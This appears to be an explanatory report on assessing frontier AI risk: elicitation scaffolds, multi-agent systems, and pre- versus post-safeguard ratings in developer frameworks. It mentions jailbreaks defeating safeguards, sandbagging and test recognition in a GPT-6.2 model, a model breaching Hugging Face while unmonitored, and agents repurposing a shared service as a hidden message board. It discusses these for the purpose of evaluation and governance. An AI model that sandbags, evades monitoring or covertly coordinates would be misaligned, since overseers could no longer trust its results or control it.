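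AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit and a simple scaffold for some comparisons, though it accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often on these tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

### Comparisons that found little difference

Some people suspected that METR's simple scaffolds understated what models could do, since companies had put a lot of work into their own coding agents. In February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 with Triframe and with OpenAI's Codex. It then repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see how far chance might explain any difference. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

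A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain this. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed. Part of the explanation may be that people usually check on commercial agents as they work, while METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by giving the absent user a short report and offering to do more.

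The comparison is limited because METR used GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had adapted for Codex, and because the software connecting the commercial agents to its tests was still rough. METR thought small improvements might help moderately. It also saw early signs that the best scaffold depends on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

Larger token budgets don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added an average of 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. On TerminalBench, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The findings are compatible because most of the improvement came at budgets below those where McFadyen and colleagues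 started measuring. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. InfoOrgBench found no reliable gain from higher reasoning effort, which used 12% more tokens and changed the average score by −1.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

METR and ARC Prize made different comparisons, which may explain why their results differ. ReAct and Triframe already let a model act, see the result and try something else, and the commercial agents refined that process. The Standard harness left out the memory that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on. Supplying a missing part can change a score far more than refining a scaffold that already works, which may have very little effect. This is an inference from a few comparisons of different models on different tasks, so a tester should still try more than one scaffold.

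### Why one round of testing gives a lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls any one-time elicitation a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and other elicitation techniques keep improving. A company tests a model with the best scaffold it has at the time, but a better one may appear six months later and let people do more with the same weights. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled without any further training.

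The token budget is part of the elicitation, so if the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, that is a clear sign that the score understates capability. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which the success rate levels off, and to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

OpenAI says it watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests when necessary. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin below the level of ability that developers consider dangerous. A buffer is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

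A test can still overstate the danger. Real networks tend to be better defended than simulated ones. The tester may also tell the agent whether each answer is correct, and an attacker may not have that help.

### What a real attacker could build

This raises the opposite worry, that a tester with expert staff and plenty of money will build a system no real attacker could match. Under its framework, OpenAI tries to avoid this with tests meant to approximate what the attacker in a particular threat scenario could get from the model, given the access that attacker would have. For example, testers would train the model further if OpenAI planned to release its weights.

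How serious the worry is depends on what the scaffold contains. A beginner might not be able to produce an answer key or a harness like the one for Opus 4.6, which encoded people's knowledge of one game. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness most realistic where something outside the model can check the result, such as whether code runs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. General scaffolds are easier to get. Anyone can buy access to a coding agent, METR found that a simple loop did about as well, and Astra wrote many of its own tools.

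Money is not much of an obstacle in cyber tasks. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts costs $200 per success. Almost any criminal could afford that, although a defended network might detect the first few failures.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success over a range of token budgets, because the low end shows what people with few resources could do and the high end shows what well-resourced people could do. They also want testers to state how many submissions the model had, what feedback it received and how the tokens were divided between runs. It would help to add how much specialist work went into the scaffold, since a token count doesn't measure that.

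The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, lists proper elicitation and consistent protocols among the things that make an assessment valid. These conflict when each model does best in a different scaffold. ARC Prize resolved this by publishing both scores with clear labels, and the same would work for the invented network attack. The tester might report 20 successes in 100 with an ordinary coding agent and $10 of tokens, and 48 with a scaffold that took specialists a month to build. The first number is a better estimate of what a beginner could do now, but the second could apply to the same beginner as soon as somebody publishes the scaffold.

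## How can a system built from several models be assessed?

Most of the scaffolds described so far surround a single model. A scaffold can also connect several models, so that one model's output becomes another's input or decides which model runs next. Such a system is a compound AI system, which Matei Zaharia and colleagues defined on the Berkeley AI Research blog in 2024 as one that combines multiple interacting components to carry out AI tasks. Databricks' *Compound AI Systems* uses their definition. The components need not all be models. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also lists simulators, code interpreters and web search tools.

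Many systems built from several models use a router, which reads each request and chooses the model that will answer it. Companies use routers to save money, and sometimes for safety, as when flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 go to an older model. Suppose a router sends 80% of requests to a small model that answers 90% of them correctly, and the rest, which are harder, to a large model that answers 70% of them correctly. The whole system then answers 86% of requests correctly. Testing each model on all the requests would not produce this figure, because in the system each model answers only the requests routed to it.

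Another form pairs a main model with a checker, a second model that reviews the main model's work and approves it, corrects it or sends it back. Other systems are teams of agents, in which a lead agent may assign parts of a task or several agents of equal standing may exchange messages as they work.

### Ten steps and a checker

Suppose a task has ten steps, the main model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Adding a checker that catches and corrects 80% of the errors leaves only 1% of steps wrong, which raises the chance of success to 0.99^10, or about 90%. A test of the main model alone would give 95% per step in both cases. If the ten steps were the stages of a cyberattack, the checker would make the attack much more likely to succeed.

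The calculation assumes that the checker never spoils correct work and that it does as well on this model's errors as it did in its own tests. Over ten steps, small departures from these assumptions change the result a lot.

| Checker | Each step succeeds | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Corrects 80% of errors | 99% | 90% |
| Corrects 40% of errors | 97% | 74% |
| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils 2% of correct steps | 97.1% | 75% |
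| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils 5% of correct steps | 94.3% | 55% |

The 40% row could apply if the checker is a copy of the main model and tends to make the same mistakes. In the last row, the system does worse than it would without a checker, even though the checker still corrects most errors.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. With no checker and the same 95% success rate at each of the ten steps, the system would succeed 95% of the time if all the errors fell in the same few runs, but only 50% of the time if no run contained more than one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a reason to doubt independence. Hardware parts tend to fail at random, at measurable rates, while software failures are systematic, so the same flaw causes the same failure whenever the conditions recur. A tester therefore has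 to run the whole task to find out how often the system succeeds.

### Teams of agents on benchmarks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares single agents with teams of agents. Every agent was a copy of Mythos 5, and Anthropic tried three harnesses.

| Harness | How the agents work together |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator with blocking subagents | A lead agent with no search or coding tools creates subagents and waits for all of them to finish |
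| Fixed-agent team | Three, five or ten agents see the full task, have the same tools and send each other messages; one of them coordinates |
| Async subagents | A lead agent creates long-lived subagents and keeps working; each subagent sees only the lead's instructions |

On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, every team scored higher than the best single agent. Async subagents did best, at 93.3%. The ten-agent team beat a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens by 4.2 points and was 2.7 times as fast. Anthropic calculated the speedup from token counts and tool time. Most of the time saved came from hard questions. On a typical easy question, the team was slower than the single agent because coordination took more time than working in parallel saved.

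In ProgramBench, agents must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic tested the second and third harnesses on 166 of the benchmark's 200 tasks. A team of five agents scored 7.9 points higher than a single agent and reached a 60% pass rate on the hidden tests 3.2 times as fast.

The teams also used more tokens, so the gains may not come from teamwork alone. On ProgramBench, each agent had its own limit of 1 million tokens, so a team of five could use five times as many as the single agent. The results cover only teams made up of copies of one model, working on ordinary tasks. They don't show what a team of different models could do or how much a team would add on a dangerous task.

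*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same computing budget, in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. Team scores ranged from 80.8% higher than the single agent's on financial analysis to 70.0% lower on a planning task. Financial analysis divides easily into parts, but each step of the planning task depends on the last, and splitting a fixed budget left each agent too little to reason with. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent that already scored above 45%. The ProgramBench team did better than a single agent above that level, but the team had extra tokens.

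Kim and colleagues also measured how far mistakes spread. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because nothing caught their mistakes before they reached the final output. A central coordinator that checked the agents' work reduced this factor to 4.4. From measurements like these, Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But the model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so a tester still has to measure how well the chosen arrangement performs.

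Adding agents can also make a team perform worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance typically rose as the first agents were added, then fell as agents repeated each other or reasoned in conflicting ways. On logic tasks, the accuracy of teams built from Llama-3.1-70B fell by about 27% as they grew from one agent to eight. Testing a team at one size is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

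### Safe components in an unsafe system

Models that are safe separately can together complete harmful tasks, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that if a forbidden result requires two abilities and each of two agents has only one, neither agent can reach it alone but the pair can. Even careful tests of each agent separately therefore can't guarantee that the pair is safe.

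Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue more broadly, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, that no method can verify the safety of every possible agent. They imagine an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will finish, and mathematicians proved long ago that no algorithm can do this for every program. If memory and running time are limited, the answer can be computed in principle, but doing so may take far too long. Testers can still gather good evidence about a particular agent.

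Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents whose harnesses update themselves by saving memories, rewriting prompts and adding tools. They give an example of two updates that are safe on their own but unsafe together. A rule lets anyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts stored in memory. One update adds Bob to the group and another adds a new account, which gives Bob access to that account.

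Zhang and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-32B, throughout and didn't design any updates to cause harm. They kept only pairs of updates for which the original system was safe and each update alone was safe and useful, then switched on both updates. The combination was unsafe in 22 of 157 pairs on a set of banking tasks, 2 of 11 on a second benchmark and 19 of 1,243 on a third. They also found 18 groups of three updates that were unsafe together although every pair within each group was safe. The rates differ partly because the benchmarks pair tasks differently, so none is a good estimate for a real product.

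### Testing the whole and disturbing its parts

An end-to-end test runs the complete system on realistic tasks and measures the outcome directly, so it needs no assumptions about how the components combine. But it covers only the combinations that come up during the test. If a dangerous combination arises once in 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 74% chance of missing it. A bad result also doesn't show which component to fix.

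To find out what each component contributes, testers can remove one at a time and rerun the tests, a method called ablation. In the ten-step example, removing the checker lowers success from 90% to 60%. But a component's contribution depends on the rest of the system. If the main model got 99% of steps right, the same checker would add only about 8 percentage points.

Ablation can also make a useful safeguard look useless. Suppose two classifiers block the same attacks. Removing either one changes nothing, so a tester might conclude that the product needs neither, but removing both lets those attacks through. Testing every combination would reveal this, but a system with ten removable components has 1,024 combinations, while removing one component at a time requires testing only 11 set-ups, including the full system.

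Fault injection means breaking a component on purpose to see how this affects the others. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) added an agent that returned only error messages to a team whose agents publish findings for the others to build on. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without it. This fault was fairly easy to survive because the broken agent published nothing and no other agent was waiting for it. An agent that published plausible but false findings would be a harder test. Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think of.

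### Analysing a control loop

Some accidents happen even though every component works as designed. Khlaaf criticises the use of failure modes and effects analysis, a hardware method that lists the ways each part can fail, because it misses failures that emerge only at the system level. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such failures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that STPA models a system as a set of controllers that act on other parts and receive feedback from them. Analysts have recently begun to use it on advanced AI.

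STPA has four steps. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one.

Suppose a company uses a main model to manage its servers. The model proposes commands, a checker approves or blocks them, and an engineer can stop the whole system. The loss to prevent is the permanent loss of customer data, and the hazard is that the system deletes files with no backup. The checker's control actions are approving and blocking commands, and its feedback includes a status message from the backup software. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the questions to ask about each control action, including whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or too long.

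| Problem with the control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The checker doesn't block a deletion after a backup has failed |
| Wrong | The checker blocks a command that would restore lost files |
| Badly timed | The engineer presses stop after the deletion has finished |
| Too long | Approval for one deletion stays valid for later ones |

The analysts then ask how the first row could happen. The backup software might correctly report "backup started", while the checker has instructions to approve a deletion once a backup message arrives. The disk is nearly full, so the main model reasonably proposes deleting old files. The checker approves, and the backup fails a minute later. Each component has worked as its designers intended, so testing it alone would probably not have revealed a problem. The analysts can now require the checker to wait for confirmation that the backup is complete,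 and testers can inject a failed backup to see whether the new rule works.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios it identifies are, and it takes a lot of expert time. Its results also depend on the diagram. Analysts who draw several agents as separate will not examine messages between them. Lu and Bengio recount that before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that were supposed to work independently had turned a shared software service into a message board. An end-to-end test with good logs is more likely to reveal a connection missing from the diagram.

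### When a component changes

Improving one component can make the system worse. Suppose the company in the ten-step example installs a new main model that gets 98% of steps right. Its remaining mistakes are subtler, and the checker corrects only 30% of them. Each step now succeeds 98.6% of the time and the whole task about 87%, down from 90%. Tests of the main model alone would show an improvement, and the company would see no reason to retest the checker, which hasn't changed.

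Repeating every test after every change soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues divide a harness into memory, prompts and skills, and tools. With ten saved items of each kind, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or three kinds, and adding one more item creates another 120. They therefore keep a map of the items that could affect safety together. When something changes, they update only the part of the map around it, and while the agent is running, they check a mapped combination before the resulting action takes effect. This method reduced the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.27% on each benchmark, with checks on 20 to 34% of proposed actions. However, a language model selects the combinations that go on the map, and the agent could act on a combination that the model overlooked.

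How much to reassess should depend on what a change can affect. A new model, tool, permission or message path alters the control structure, so it calls for a new STPA and new end-to-end tests, including tests of dangerous capabilities if the change could make the system more capable. Testing the affected interactions may be enough for a reworded prompt, but one of the updates that gave Bob access was a prompt edit, so testers should judge a change by its effects rather than by the kind of file it alters. Small changes can also add up, so there is reason to repeat the full end-to-end tests from time to time, even if no single change seems to need them.

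Assessing such a system requires a record of what has changed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis. The hazards it found included an unlogged model call and governing rules that changed between runs. Test results apply to a particular combination of model versions, prompts, tools and permissions, and a company that doesn't record these can't tell whether the system it is running is the one that passed.

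## Do developers rate risk before or after safeguards?

In the invented example, the network attack succeeded 48 times in 100 when the model had tools, and 5 times in 100 when testers also had to get past the product's safeguards. The company still needs a rule for which result determines whether it can release the product. Using the higher rate could keep a well-protected product off the market, while using the lower rate relies on the safeguards continuing to work. OpenAI has tried two ways of combining such results.

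### OpenAI's two scores in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each model two scores, one without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and one with them (post-mitigation), in every risk category it covered, such as cybersecurity. Both scores used the same four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

Release depended on the post-mitigation score. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that, under that policy, OpenAI could not release a model above medium risk. OpenAI could keep developing a model that still scored high with its safeguards on, but not one that scored critical. So if refusal training and a classifier lowered a model's cybersecurity score from high to medium, OpenAI could sell access to it.

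Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI's testing rules. For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI promised to test versions of the model trained for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards. For the post-mitigation score, it promised to rerun evaluations with the safeguards in place. Stein-Perlman, a severe critic of OpenAI's safety record, says the company ignored the promise about special training. He also calls the post-mitigation test "totally inadequate", because safeguards usually stop someone who simply asks the question, but a user can get round them with a jailbreak.

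Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 dangerous questions without safeguards, 4 with them, and 120 once someone finds the right jailbreak. The 4 is a fair estimate for a user who gives up after the first refusal, but a serious attacker probably won't. A post-mitigation score can avoid this flaw in the test if the testers attack the safeguards. The 5 in 100 for the invented product is much better evidence because its testers did their best to get around the classifier.

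### Separate reports since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the two scores with two reports. It removed the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work, and kept High and Critical as capability thresholds. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

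The three categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline is fixed so, unlike a measure of marginal risk, the threshold doesn't move when other companies release better models.

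The first report, the Capabilities Report, covers what the model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available. This is a system-level test without the safeguards. Testing starts with automated tests, and OpenAI has decided in advance what score on them would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold.

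The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, which might include expert red teaming or laboratory work. It also considers how sound the tests were, so a score alone doesn't determine the rating.

The second report, the Safeguards Report, covers a particular deployment. It lists the ways severe harm could happen there, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more restricted deployment. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

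The consequences of a High rating depend on the category:

| Category | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale use inside the company |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework does not detail these safeguards, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

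Keeping the reports separate makes it easier to see when old evidence no longer applies. If OpenAI lets customers train a model further, or releases its weights, it has to reassess the model even though the weights haven't changed. A classifier on OpenAI's servers might have been central to the old Safeguards Report, but it gives no protection when someone runs a downloaded copy.

OpenAI doesn't completely separate capability from safeguards. It allows a Safeguards Report to include the argument that a model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously, which is a claim about capability. OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system with weaker protection. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

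Stein-Perlman thought the new structure showed clearer thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. He mainly objected to the standard for release, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement, but Stein-Perlman replied that it could apply to any dangerous capability and doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. The 2023 rule at least had a level that a model could fail to reach, although OpenAI also judged for itself whether a model was at medium or high.

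### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said in the 2025 framework that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training and promised to "evolve" the framework. Journalists, including Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the promised change as a rewrite.

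As of late November 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework on 1 September. On 28 September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, applies parts of the company's approach to new laws in California and the EU but keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

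The April 2025 rules therefore appear to remain in force, with additions in later posts. OpenAI had expected to update the rules before reaching the Critical level, but it reached that level first and set out the safeguards for it in the posts instead.

These events also show that capability ratings matter before a company considers releasing a model. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which is a reason not to monitor weak ones. But a company that underestimates a model may leave monitoring off. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief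 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this happened with the model that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use, and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model needs a safety review to advance. During research, the company relies more on isolating and monitoring the model because it has less evidence about how the model will behave. Each judgement of residual risk therefore applies to one stage, and the company needs a new one when it gives the model wider access.

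### How the other frameworks compare

OpenAI credits Anthropic with the idea of paired capability and safeguards reports, and drew on Meta's framework when choosing which risks to track. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives a date for each version.

| Framework | What the company rates | What a threshold triggers | What permits release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Risk without safeguards, then with them | Limits on release and further development | A post-mitigation score of medium or lower |
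| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability with good scaffolds and almost no refusals | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A judgement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Capability without safety training that could hide it | Stronger security and deployment safeguards | A judgement that the required safeguards are in place |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability, against critical capability levels | Security measures and a safety case | A judgement that the safety case is adequate |
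| Meta, February 2025 | How far the model would enable a defined catastrophe, with safeguards considered | No release at high risk; a stop to development at critical risk | Residual risk no higher than moderate |

Meta's version is the closest to OpenAI's 2023 rule because Meta's risk levels take safeguards into account. A model could be capable of enabling a catastrophe and still stay below the critical level if Meta could control the risk in the planned deployment. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the same model would keep its Critical rating however good the safeguards were. Anthropic has since moved to version 3 of its policy, which uses Risk Reports to consider capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

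The word "high" therefore means different things in different frameworks, and even in two versions of OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a high post-mitigation score prevented release. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with Critical ratings for cybersecurity. Those ratings leave out safeguards, which the 2023 rule counted, so they don't show that either model would have failed the 2023 test. Making that comparison would require a post-mitigation score for each model.

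### The case for publishing both ratings

In March 2025, Dillon Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued that companies should report results from both before and after safeguards are applied. They wrote that either result alone can give a misleading picture of a model's safety.

The reason is easiest to see with a simple calculation. Let c be the chance that an attack succeeds if the safeguards don't stop it, and q the share of attempts that get past them. The success rate with safeguards on is then

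c × q.

The numbers for these three products are invented.

| Product | Success without safeguards (c) | Attempts that get past (q) | Success with safeguards | Success if a new jailbreak raises q to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.6% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% | 40% |

A's model can do very little, while B's model is dangerous but has good safeguards. The two look equally safe if only the results with safeguards are reported. If the safeguards fail or somebody steals the weights, B's model becomes 40 or 50 times as likely to complete an attack, and A's hardly changes. To know which company needs tight security, a government has to see the results without safeguards.

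Someone who sees only those results would think B and C are equally dangerous. But C's safeguards stop fewer than half of the attacks, and a customer can misuse it today. A regulator who treated B and C alike would either hold back a product with good protection or allow one with poor protection. The company that makes C would also have less reason to improve its safeguards, since doing so wouldn't affect its rating.

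The calculation assumes that attempts which get past the safeguards are as likely to succeed as the blocked attempts would have been. That may be wrong, because an attacker who disguises a request might get a less useful answer, or the safeguards might stop only clumsy attackers who would have failed anyway. The calculation also assumes that the tests with and without safeguards use the same tasks, scaffold and number of attempts. If a company tests the unprotected model with a better scaffold, the difference between the scores will include the effect of the scaffold.

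Bowen and colleagues demonstrated their proposal on four models and warned that the thresholds they used were arbitrary. A different threshold could put the same model in a different group, so the demonstration shows how the reporting would work but doesn't establish that any of the four was safe. Because the models are now old, their results are little help in judging models on sale in late 2026. The argument doesn't depend on these results, because products like A, B and C could exist at any level of capability.

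They recommended that companies give both sets of results to approved government bodies, that evaluators use standard methods, and that public safety reports meet a minimum level of transparency. Standard methods matter because c and q are hard to compare between companies that use different tests.

### What a capability rating can miss

Even a rating made before safeguards can be too low, because one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI needs an upper bound to know that a model can't do something dangerous. Like Davidson and colleagues, he suggests a safety buffer, and he criticises the 2025 framework for not mentioning one.

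Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its capability rating will be too low even if it never refuses a question. OpenAI's framework proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or using a cautious estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

By November 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He notes that results on one group of biological tests had fallen slightly, and he worries about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The small fall could also be chance, and recognising a test isn't evidence of failing it on purpose, but it does make a low score less reassuring.

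On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the whole industry should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

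exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity has advantages as a standard shared by competitors. Measuring it requires no scaffold or dangerous questions, and refusals don't affect it in the usual way because the model only has to predict existing text.

But perplexity is only loosely related to any particular harm. Filtering the biology out of a model's training data might make it much less useful to a bioterrorist while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text on average. Tools can also change what a system does without changing the perplexity of the model inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzle games nearly tripled with better memory and no new training, so a perplexity threshold would not have detected any of the improvement. Judging misuse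 would still depend mostly on tests of specific abilities.

### What companies publish and what they hold back

OpenAI's recent system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, report much more than the old pair of scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on jailbreak resistance, alignment, how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour, and the capabilities that the Preparedness Framework covers. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates capabilities from safeguards, and lists different evaluations for the High and Critical biological thresholds.

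According to the card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reports that the models became less resistant to jailbreaks during development and that it adjusted their refusals in response. That finding concerns the safeguards, so it would not have changed the capability ratings. The card covers how dangerous OpenAI thinks each model could be and what safeguards it has, but the 2025 framework doesn't produce a second rating, on the same scale, for the model with its safeguards. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5 allows a more direct comparison.

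OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations for each of the three categories, its reasons for deploying a major model and, for models beyond High, information about the safeguards. It reserves the right to summarise or redact any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. The safety reason for withholding information is strongest for details. A bioterrorist could learn which questions are worth a jailbreak from a list of the laboratory problems that an unprotected model solved, whereas disclosing only that the model has reached High would reveal much less.

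Much of the expertise on nuclear weapons is classified. OpenAI says nobody can fully study how these weapons are developed outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult the US government on how to assess the risk. The law might prevent a company from publishing the most informative results, or even from running the tests on its own.

Competition is a weaker but real reason for secrecy, because detailed scores can reveal how fast a company is improving. OpenAI called its perplexity results competitively sensitive when it published them in November, and said it was publishing them to help establish a shared measure of progress. Companies also have a less respectable motive, which Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2024. A developer that finds its model useful for hacking may have to admit that it released the model anyway.

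Bowen and colleagues propose giving the full results to a government body, which would let someone outside the company check them without making dangerous details public. OpenAI no longer guarantees outside checks. In 2023, it promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations and the corresponding safeguards. Stein-Perlman says the company ignored that promise. Under the 2025 replacement, which he calls "weaker but more honest", OpenAI arranges outside tests of capabilities or safeguards when it decides that a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available.

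## When do safeguards justify releasing a dangerous model?

The easiest way to defend a release is to show that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this an inability safety case. Once tests suggest that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer needs what DeepMind calls a control safety case, an argument that safeguards will keep the risk tolerably low even if the model is dangerous.

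OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its models' limitations had so far made it confident they were safe to deploy, and that it would soon need reliable safeguards.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

The framework names three claims that OpenAI can make about malicious users. Robustness means that they can't get dangerous help from the model. Usage monitoring means that if some do get it, the company will stop them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Trust-based access means that the people who can use the model won't misuse it. At least one of these claims has to deal adequately with each plausible known route to severe harm. A separate set of claims covers harm that a misaligned model might do by itself.

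| Claim | Safeguards that could support it | Evidence that OpenAI would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Refusal training; removing dangerous knowledge from the model | How much effort red teams need to succeed; results of jailbreak bounties; how common jailbreaks were in earlier products |
| Usage monitoring | Classifiers, human investigators, bans, reports to the police | How much misuse each monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms; how fast staff respond and fix known jailbreaks; how many accounts a tester can open undetected |
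| Trust-based access | Identity checks; stronger abilities for trusted customers only | Signs of abuse as the company gradually admits more users |

Trust-based access has the least evidence to support it. OpenAI's only suggestion is to widen access in stages and watch for abuse, but an untrustworthy customer already has the model by the time abuse appears.

OpenAI also specifies how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. Stein-Perlman criticised the method of rerunning capability tests on the protected model, and the framework itself describes that method as "flawed".

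### Estimating the remaining risk

A simple formula connects the three claims to the amount of harm. Let N be the number of serious attempts at an attack each year, b the share that get past blocking, m the share of those that the company catches in time, and d the amount that the model's help adds to an attacker's chance of success. The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is

N × b × (1 − m) × d.

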